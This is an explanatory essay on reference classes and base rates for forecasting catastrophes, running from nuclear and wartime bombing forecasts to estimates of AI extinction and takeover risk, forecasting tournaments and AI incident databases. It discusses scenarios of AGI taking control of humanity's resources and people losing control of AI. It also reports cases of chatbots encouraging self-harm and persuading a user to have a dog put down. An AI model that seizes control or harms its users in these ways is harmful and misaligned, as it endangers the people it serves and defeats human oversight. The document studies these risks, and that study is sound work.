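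Many people credit deterrence, the fear of retaliation, for the low death toll from nuclear weapons since 1945. The *Nuclear Weapon Risks Briefing* (2025) quotes President Eisenhower's conclusion that "you can't have this kind of war", because there would not be enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets. If they are right, the weapons have killed few people because leaders feared how many a nuclear war would kill. The low toll then cannot serve as a limit on a future one, because it depends on leaders continuing to fear a nuclear war and to control their own forces.

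Others think the world has been lucky, or that 81 years is too short to judge. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1945, the world would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 5% a year, that chance would have been only 1.6%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but almost no evidence against a risk of 1%.

Near misses add information that a count of wars leaves out. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false. People who emphasize the role of luck point out how much depended on one man, while those who trust the safeguards reply that his superiors might not have launched missiles even if he had believed the alarm.

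Suppose there have been ten such incidents. If each had a one in ten chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 35%, so the outcome is not very surprising. If each had a one in three chance, the chance of avoiding war was under 2%. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is fair evidence that most near misses were not extremely close, but each could still have carried a serious risk. To narrow the estimate, historians have to find out what other safeguards remained in each case and whether they would have worked.

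### British forecasts of death from the air

British officials, by contrast, overestimated the casualties that conventional bombing would cause. German raids on Britain in the First World War killed 1,413 people, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), a British government history post. *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social services, reports in its chapter *The Expected Attack* that the raids caused 16 casualties, dead and injured, per ton of bombs across the whole country. But the Air Staff expected the next war to centre on London, where sixteen night raids had caused 52 casualties per ton, so in 1924 it adopted a round figure of 50 per ton.

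That figure came from only 21 tons of bombs, and two of the raids accounted for more than 40% of the casualties. In a footnote to *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss says that British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the 1,088 casualties and a rush to a shelter caused another 28. Another official source put the weight of bombs at 24.5 tons. Excluding those 158 casualties and using the higher tonnage lowers the rate to about 38 casualties per ton.

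By 1937 most senior civil officials no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton had come from, but they kept multiplying it by growing estimates of German air power. At that rate, about 600 tons a day for sixty days would cause 1.8 million casualties, which matches the total in a 1937 government estimate of 600,000 killed and 1.2 million injured. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need up to 2.8 million hospital beds, and in April 1939 it sent local authorities a million burial forms.

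The Spanish Civil War seemed to confirm these fears. In March 1938, about 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona. British planners used these raids, which were among the worst of the war, to raise their estimate to 72 casualties per ton. About a year later, the Home Office received data for nearly the whole war, which showed that 730 tons of bombs had caused an average of only 17.2 casualties per ton.

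In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compares the forecasts with what happened:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | nearly 10,000 tons in two weeks | less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities in 1940 and 1941 |
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | about 60,000 in the whole war |

The two broader records, 16 casualties per ton for Britain and 17.2 for Barcelona, would both have predicted the casualty rate well. The British match is partly a coincidence, because the figure of 16 included raids on thinly populated places. Many people also left the cities or slept in shelters, which a fixed rate per ton did not account for. The Germans mostly bombed at night, when a ton of bombs caused about a third fewer casualties than by day. They began their main attack a year later than planners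 had feared, which gave the government time to prepare.

Officials underestimated the scale of a less dramatic harm, homelessness. Bombs drove about 35 people out of their homes for every civilian killed.

The high forecasts, though wrong about Britain, did not overstate how deadly bombing could be. On the night of 9 March 1945, American aircraft dropped about 1,700 tons of mostly incendiary bombs on Tokyo, where houses were largely wooden. The bombs killed at least 80,000 people, or nearly 50 per ton, about double the 24 that British planners had assumed. A limit on future bombing deaths based on the London Blitz would have proved far too low within four years.

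### Poison gas

Between the wars, many people expected bombers to drop poison gas on cities. By the end of 1937, the British government had stored 19.5 million filter containers for gas masks. In 1938, British planners assumed that gas might make up a quarter of the bomb load.

Germany never dropped gas on Britain. One common explanation is that masks had made such an attack much less useful. In *ARP*, a book on air raid precautions, Haldane (1938) wrote that a mask would protect its wearer against phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, at one part per thousand. Without a mask, a single breath at that concentration would probably kill. He acknowledged that no mask could protect someone in a room full of pure phosgene, but considered the protection very nearly complete in practice. The other common explanation is fear of retaliation, which is hard to separate from the first because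 German leaders could see Britain preparing.

The forecast was wrong only about the use that planners had in mind. Nazi Germany murdered more than two million people with gas in camps and vans, where the victims had no protection and could not retaliate. The low losses from gas bombs did not bound the number of people gas could kill when those safeguards were missing.

Gas masks and air raid shelters worked because they blocked the ways these weapons killed. The bombs of 1940 did harm in much the same way as those of 1918, by blast, splinters and falling buildings, so casualties per ton in the earlier war were still a useful guide. The atomic bomb made those figures almost useless, because one aircraft could deliver the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT or more.

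### How often technology jumps

The atomic bomb shows that a technology can far exceed its past trend, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of travel across the Atlantic. They found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, or roughly 10% per century.

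Grace warns that these rates are too high for an ordinary technology, because her team chose trends in which it expected to find jumps and even offered a bounty for suggestions. A list of famous surprises is an even worse guide to how often forecasts fail. Atomic bombs, Covid-19 and the mortgage crash all belong on such a list because forecasts failed. Estimating the failure rate would also require counting the many forgotten cases in which a trend continued. Failed prophecies of doom need the same care, since people remember the predicted gas attack that never came better than a warning that proved roughly right.

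A technology's fame is a poor guide to whether it caused a jump in progress. Grace's team found no jump from penicillin in progress against syphilis, measured by deaths or cases, and no clear jump from the cotton gin. The two AI trends the team studied, in chess and image recognition, were fairly smooth, but two trends are too few to support a general conclusion.

Most of the ten large jumps had little to do with harm. They include an Egyptian pyramid, a bridge, an enormous steamship and two telegraph cables. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles high, compared with a previous record of about one mile. But the shells were small, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. The atomic bomb fits this pattern, since it brought a huge jump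 in energy per kilogram but no clear jump in energy per dollar.

Knowing the mechanism sometimes made a jump predictable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it begins coasting at thousands of miles an hour. Anyone who followed the growing range of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted that the first intercontinental missile would be far faster than any aircraft. But theory can also suggest a limit that turns out to be wrong. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance, above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducts above 90 kelvin.

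One jump is often a sign of more to come. In 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but explosives fit the pattern. The energy per kilogram of the best bombs rose another thousandfold between 1945 and 1960. After a jump, an analyst should stop extending the old trend and look for a limit in the new mechanism, such as the most energy a kilogram of nuclear fuel can release.

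## Reference classes proposed for AI, and how forecasts built on them have fared

AI's history is too short to estimate a rate of AI catastrophes from, so people who want a base rate borrow one from something else, such as past disasters, earlier inventions or the animals humans have driven extinct.

### Disasters since 1500

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, used large losses of human life from any cause as his reference class. For *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and kept the events that killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Of these 85 events, 33 were wars, 28 were famines and 15 were epidemics. Since 1500, eleven of them killed at least 1% within a decade, which gave him a base rate of 2% a year.

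Above the 1% mark, the frequency of these disasters fell roughly as one over their severity, a power law with a tail exponent α of 1. Disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity should then be a tenth as common as those that kill at least 1%, at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. If the law held up to 100%, the extinction rate would be one in 5,000 a year. That is nearly three times the loosest limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from 200,000 years of human survival, so the process behind past disasters cannot have followed this law as far as extinction.

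The law also fails for smaller disasters. It predicts one event killing at least 0.1% of humanity every five years, but the lists contain only about one every twelve years. Steinhardt suggests that the lists may be missing smaller events or that the true curve may be log-normal. The lists are probably missing larger disasters too, because famines appear to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, although better farming should have made them rarer.

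No technological accident has come close to killing 1% of humanity. Steinhardt concluded that the presence of a new technology alone cannot raise the risk far above the base rate, since people have developed many technologies without a disaster on that scale. This conclusion depends on which deaths one attributes to technology. The lists count the Second World War as a war, although aircraft and artillery did much of the killing. The record is good evidence that technology seldom causes a great disaster by itself, but weaker evidence that it has not made wars and epidemics larger.

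Steinhardt then looked for features that the real causes shared. To do global harm, something must either be very large from the start, like a change in climate, or have a way to spread. Germs and invasive species spread by reproducing, and armies by coordinating. Victims also fare worse when they have had no chance to adapt.

The extinction of other animals fits this account. Most predators do not wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and a predator that eats too many of them starves. But humans ate many kinds of food, so they could keep hunting a species after it became rare. About 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with the roughly 4% that Steinhardt would expect at the normal rate. He follows a review that concluded humans were a major cause, with climate change adding to the damage.

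AI shares several of these features. Programs can copy themselves and adapt quickly to new data, and developers could train them to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. Steinhardt started from a 5% base rate for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years, then added 10 percentage points for AI. A third of his 15% estimate therefore came from the historical record and the rest from his own judgement.

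The shared features are a reason to examine AI more closely than most inventions, but they are not enough to estimate the probability of a disaster. Steinhardt found them by studying disasters, and most things that reproduce or coordinate have never caused one. For an estimate, he would also have to count the harmless germs, species and organisations that have these features.

Steinhardt also left open whether years are the right unit for measuring how often disasters occur. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the nineteen centuries before. If disasters kept pace with those doublings, they should be far more frequent per decade now than in earlier centuries, but he saw no sign of this in the data.

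### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, combined many reference classes instead of choosing one. The subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this case means AI that surpasses humans in general ability. The main estimates for a period of fifty years were:

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
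|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Share of other species it drives extinct | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
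| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2 in 10 billion | 59% | 2.3% |

Estimates of the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how these classes were combined. Freitas-Groff presents the figures as starting points that people should adjust, and has little confidence in some of them. For example, the estimate based on AI systems to date extends a curve from a handful of deaths to 8 billion.

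Much of the range comes from the choice of average. The ordinary weighted mean of all the classes is about 4%. A weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together instead of adding the probabilities, is about 0.03%. As with Grilo's rival curves for war deaths, the ordinary mean is correct if each weight is the chance that its class is the right comparison. Under the ordinary mean, giving the species class even a 10% chance of being right puts the risk at 0.67% or more, whatever the other classes imply. But the weights, and therefore the answer, are a matter of intuition.

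The choices within a class matter just as much. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, which gives a rate of 50%. But humans are one of eight living great ape species, and the other seven are not known to have wiped out any species. Freitas-Groff therefore divided by eight to get 6.25% for a typical great ape. Dividing by the 450 or so primate species gives 0.11%. The three figures differ only in which animals count as "intelligent".

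Alexander gave a base rate of about 100% for earlier human species, which might seem a closer comparison. Freitas-Groff told a reader that *Homo sapiens* may have caused the extinction of one human species out of about 18, with climate and interbreeding explaining many of the other disappearances. That would make the rate about 6%. Freitas-Groff left the class out because the evidence was too unclear, and such evidence certainly does not support a rate of 100%.

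Freitas-Groff answered the complaint that such comparisons end in "reference class tennis" by saying that some classes are still more plausible than others. Collecting the classes also shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Someone who expects humans to fare as mammoths did will worry much more than someone who compares AGI with other proposed threats to humanity.

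The same method also gave an estimate of 5% to 60% for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control. Humans might or might not consent to this, so the estimate doesn't measure harm, but it suggests that a bound on extinction would leave out much of what AGI might change.

### What a clean list of inventions implies

The reference class of earlier inventions is the closest to the everyday argument that technology has never destroyed humanity. Freitas-Groff listed past inventions that could reasonably have made people fear an extinction-scale catastrophe, and found that none of them caused one.

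To get a probability from a list with no catastrophes, an analyst needs a prior belief about the rate. Freitas-Groff used a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing beliefs about an unknown rate. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which act like imaginary past cases: *a* catastrophes and *b* safe outcomes. After *n* real inventions without a catastrophe, the estimated chance for the next one is:

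*a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

Freitas-Groff set both parameters to 0.5, a common choice for assuming little, which gives an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1). Laplace's rule sets both to 1, which gives 1/(*n* + 2). A sceptic who initially expected only one threatening invention in a hundred to cause extinction might choose 0.01 and 0.99, which gives 0.01/(*n* + 1).

Freitas-Groff counted the inventions in three ways, and the published estimates correspond to about 81, 9 and 7 cases:

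| What counts as a case | Cases | Freitas-Groff's prior | Laplace's rule | Sceptic's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| Each distinct category of threatening invention | 9 | 5% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Past inventions, if as many seemed threatening as among today's emerging technologies | 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 0.13% |

The estimate varies about tenfold with the way of counting and about a hundredfold with the prior. The list cannot show which method or prior is right. A clean record also does not imply zero risk. Under Freitas-Groff's prior, even the roughly one hundred inventions that Alexander mentioned would give a risk of 0.5%.

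Freitas-Groff thought these estimates were probably too high because they start from an even chance that the first threatening invention destroys humanity, and because they ignore humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. The first point is a good reason to lower them, but the second is weaker because that survival bounds only the risk from natural dangers.

An analyst can avoid the prior by calculating a zero-count bound. With 81 cases, a clean record would have had only a 1% chance if the risk per case were 5.5%. The risk that gives the same 1% chance is 40% with nine cases and 49% with seven. So if nine categories is the right count, the record can rule out a risk above 40% per category, but not one of 20%.

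### Whether AI has a reference class at all

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this whole approach. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster can justify a probability: counting similar past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement.

They argue that counting past cases fails because extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are no guide to the two main uncertainties, whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. Theory fails because nobody has a model of AI comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control AGI. Forecasters are left with judgement,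 and nobody has a record of correct judgements about human extinction.

Their objection is mainly political. They think a government that restricts what people may do owes those people reasons they could accept, and that an unexplained estimate of 10% is not such a reason. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden particular companies and users. They do not object to researchers or companies making such forecasts.

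A reader of the essay replied that if existential risk is uncertain, it could be high as well as negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't also want policies that would help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

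Defenders of forecasting add that a word such as "negligible" also expresses a probability, only less clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a 15% chance of AI catastrophe optimistic, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high to be optimistic, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

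One reader pointed out that AI risk has no natural baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is the chance of an impact if nobody acts. AI has no equivalent because the companies that make it more powerful also try to make it controllable so that customers will buy it. Two forecasters who give different probabilities may therefore disagree about the technology, or they may be assuming different amounts of safety work.

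Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that no base rate for AI is precise enough to settle a policy. A low estimate doesn't follow from that and needs a separate argument. They offer one by placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but that is a principle about political freedom, not evidence about AI.

### Whether the exemption makes the fear untestable

If AI has no reference class, people who fear it can dismiss any reassuring precedent, and AgentMa (2026) argues in the forum post *But AI is Different* that they often do. When a sceptic points out that rulers have controlled hostile populations for thousands of years, the reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any human population. When a sceptic says that neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly pursue one goal, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find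 a way to do so.

AgentMa calls this premise "self-sealing" because no observation could change its defenders' minds. They can place superintelligence outside every sample, assume that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and describe the system so vaguely that it differs in whatever way the argument requires. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts give probabilities as far apart as 1% and 50%. The post adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented machine should be less reliable.

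One commenter replied that precedent is more useful for some questions than for others. The spread of earlier technologies is a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI. But the fact that electricity and television did not automate all mental work is poor evidence that AI won't, because AI has a much clearer way of doing so. For the risk of humans losing power to AI, the commenter saw no good alternative to reasoning from concepts, though this can easily go wrong.

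AgentMa's criticism applies to people who claim that a technology is different without saying how, but not to those who name a specific difference that others can check. In 1939, physicists had good reason to say that uranium was unlike every earlier explosive, because they had measured the energy of fission. Steinhardt's claims that AI can copy itself and coordinate in large groups are also testable, as is the prediction that AI systems will speed up AI research. Anyone who makes such claims should be able to name a result that would lower their estimate.

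Historians' disagreements are a reason for doubt about any detailed forecast, including a forecast that people will keep AI under control.

### Lists of false alarms

In another version of the argument, the reference class is past warnings about technology rather than past inventions. In a public debate on AI risk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun recalled that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought passengers on fast trains would be unable to breathe. The investor Marc Andreessen has made a similar point about fire. On this argument, people are probably overestimating the danger of AI because they overestimated those earlier dangers.

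Critics object that LeCun's list suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some test. His examples are on the list because they turned out to be safe enough to keep. Airships, some pesticides and certain food additives also attracted warnings, and those warnings were right. Using the list as evidence about AI assumes that AI belongs with the safe technologies, which is the point in dispute.

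The objection is correct, but it does not show that warnings are usually right. A list of ninety false alarms would be the same whether ten other warnings came true or nine hundred did. To learn how often warnings are right, someone would have to collect them before knowing how they turned out, then count the true and false ones. That count would be useful for harms like those from pesticides, but it could not settle the question of human extinction, because no one would be left to record a confirmed case.

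A better defence of the optimists' view is that many technologies became safe because engineers learned from accidents. Early engines often caught fire, for example, so designers added firewalls and fire suppression. This explains why past losses stayed limited, and people can check whether a new technology allows the same kind of learning. The defence applies to AI only if people can still correct the first serious failures after they happen, which those who fear extinction doubt.

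### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters with a good record might offer a way around these disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-term events unusually well. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

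The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave at least 12% and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters, a quarter gave at least 1% and another quarter gave almost zero.

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for being persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found that forecasters mostly speculated in the same way as everyone else, for example about whether an AI might prefer to seek resources in space. A later study by the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

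Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in the usual way, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what others would forecast. The method has worked on some subjects, where people who study a question harder tend to converge on the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works here, because there is so little evidence to study. They also worry that participants in any future tournament will stay close to the medians from 2022.

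The two groups may differ because of who joins them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, which would raise the experts' estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with ideas about AI safety were the least concerned. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether studying the arguments makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to study them.

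### Which group predicted AI progress better

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 short-term questions from the tournament were known. Four concerned AI's performance on tests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
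|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each outcome about two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Together, the four results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one if the questions were independent, but the evidence is weaker than that because a general improvement in language models raises all four scores.

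Experts also predicted faster change than superforecasters did in other fields, but there progress was slower than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or they may have shared a common tendency among experts to be optimistic about their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

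The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The typical participant did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or about unlikely events that did not happen.

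Forecasters in other contests have also underestimated AI progress. Steinhardt ran a contest on AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the professional superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. AI researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Steinhardt's predictions and the Metaculus crowd's were the best calibrated.

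In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over fifteen years. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave a 5% chance of AI solving one of these problems that year, and cites this as an example of a forecast that was too low.

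Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, even though AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. A single underestimate would be a weak reason to distrust the forecasters, but repeated errors in the same direction are much harder to explain by bad luck.

The superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank 7 and electricity 8. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expert rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster rating from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them.

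On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Both groups expected AI to reach that success rate on tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but a model had already passed three hours in early May, before the survey closed.

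### From predicting progress to predicting catastrophe

The tournament does not support the conclusion that the experts' 3% is a better estimate than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

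A forecast of extinction from AI combines at least two judgements: the chance that people build AI powerful enough to cause extinction, and the chance that such AI then does. Test scores are evidence about the first. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by assuming a 50% chance of powerful AI and a 0.76% chance that it would then cause extinction. Even if surprising progress made powerful AI certain, the forecast would only double. That correction could explain the whole gap between the groups only if the superforecasters had put the chance of powerful AI below about 13%.

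Judgements about the speed of AI progress and its danger are partly linked, since faster progress may leave less time for safety work. Someone who underestimated the speed may therefore have underestimated the danger too. But a person can expect AI to have an enormous effect and still think the effect will be good. In the 2026 survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

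Narayanan and Kapoor argued that if governments trust either specialists or superforecasters, it should be the superforecasters, because specialists have usually made worse forecasts. In results published since then, specialists appear to have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters, but neither group has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

The next questions from the tournament resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The answer will again be evidence mainly about AI progress.

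### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerated risk

Even a long record may not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a different set of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports less than 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%.

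F is the better forecaster, but the scores hardly show it. Two common scoring rules are the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G:

1. Call G's minimum ε (epsilon), here 0.01. The two forecasters behave differently only for events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total.
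2. On those events, F's average advantage is roughly ε with the logarithmic score and ε² with the Brier score.
3. Over all events, the advantage is therefore only about ε² or ε³, which is one in ten thousand or one in a million.
4. Luck makes each score vary, with a variance of about 0.1. The average of *N* scores then varies by about √(0.1/*N*), and this has to be much smaller than F's advantage.
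5. *N* must therefore be around 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

With ε at 0.01, that comes to about a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can tell from a track record whether a forecaster systematically exaggerates rare risks.

The numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events, so one of them can get luckier questions. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough with the logarithmic score. If the comparison uses only the questions to which G answered 1%, about 1,000 are enough.

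A gross exaggeration is even easier to detect, and detecting it doesn't require a second forecaster. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If the 1% figures were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%, by the 3/*n* rule. Checking the rare forecasts separately would reveal the exaggeration even if an overall score hid it.

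Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens. They think this encourages uncertain people to report the high end of their range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%, which is close to the top. But that figure is high because it is the correct overall probability under the formula of Ord and colleagues, not because of the score.

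To apply the 300-forecast test to AI, researchers would need a large set of possible rare events whose outcomes will be clear within a few years and do not all depend on the same cause. They could use smaller dangers, such as particular kinds of industrial accident or disease outbreak. Passing the test would show that a forecaster does not exaggerate rare risks of those kinds. Whether that skill extends to forecasting human extinction depends on how similar extinction is to those smaller dangers, so the reference class problem remains.

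## What AI incidents and insurers' data can show so far

The record of losses from AI is short but growing. Researchers collect reports of harm in public databases, and insurers study the losses because they will have to pay for some of them.

### How a case enters the record

Two public databases hold most of the known cases. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), mostly news articles, and editors review them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID. The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. More than a third of its entries are therefore not losses, and the AIID also accepts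 cases of "near harm".

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, only one in 64 would enter the database. The chance of inclusion varies widely by type of harm. A fatal crash of a driverless car is likely to be included, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't be, because no victim can afford to pursue the case and no journalist reports it.

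Slow harms are missing for a different reason. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. The paper's sources define an incident as a single event, so a gradual loss of work for artists would not appear. When a report left unclear whether anyone was harmed, Li and colleagues assumed that someone was. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong.

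These gaps can distort the tail in either direction. Missing many minor cases makes severe ones look more common than they are, while missing slow and widespread harms leaves some of the largest totals out of the data. Seismologists can estimate the magnitude below which an earthquake catalogue is incomplete, but nobody has a similar estimate for AI incidents.

New laws will add little to the public record. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, without requiring the authorities to publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of leading developers and a few extreme kinds of event.

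### More incidents or more use

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because incidents also increase when more people use it. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate exposure, the number of occasions when harm could occur, separately from the harm. Their main example is Americans who seek support from chatbots for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

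The databases were hard to interpret on their own. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but excluding duplicates and general articles left only one case for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AIID, the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,000 and 110,000, nearly all because of two articles about broad patterns.

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT were more useful. About 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the share of poor responses fell as newer models replaced older ones. Assuming that other chatbots resemble ChatGPT, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that relevant conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful ones rose by two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that were harmful therefore fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for errors in these estimates,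 they gave a 59% chance that use is growing while harm per conversation falls, and a 32% chance that the data are inconclusive.

The method failed for cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported, so Mengesha and colleagues labelled both trends unclassifiable. The record of deliberate harm therefore lacks the number of attempts, which is needed even for a bound based on zero recorded events.

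### Why severity ratings cannot support a fitted tail

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) adds severity ratings to the AIID's reports. It rates ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental, from 0 to 5. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description.

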